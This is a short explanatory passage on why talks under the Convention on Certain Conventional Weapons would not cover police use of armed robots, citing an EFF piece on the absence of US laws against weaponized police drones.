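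Even a binding agreement would probably not have covered policing. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A robot that shot a protester in peacetime would normally fall outside it, although human rights law would still apply. EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) used the talks to draw attention to the lack of American laws against armed police drones and robots. For now, national and local lawmakers decide whether police may use them.
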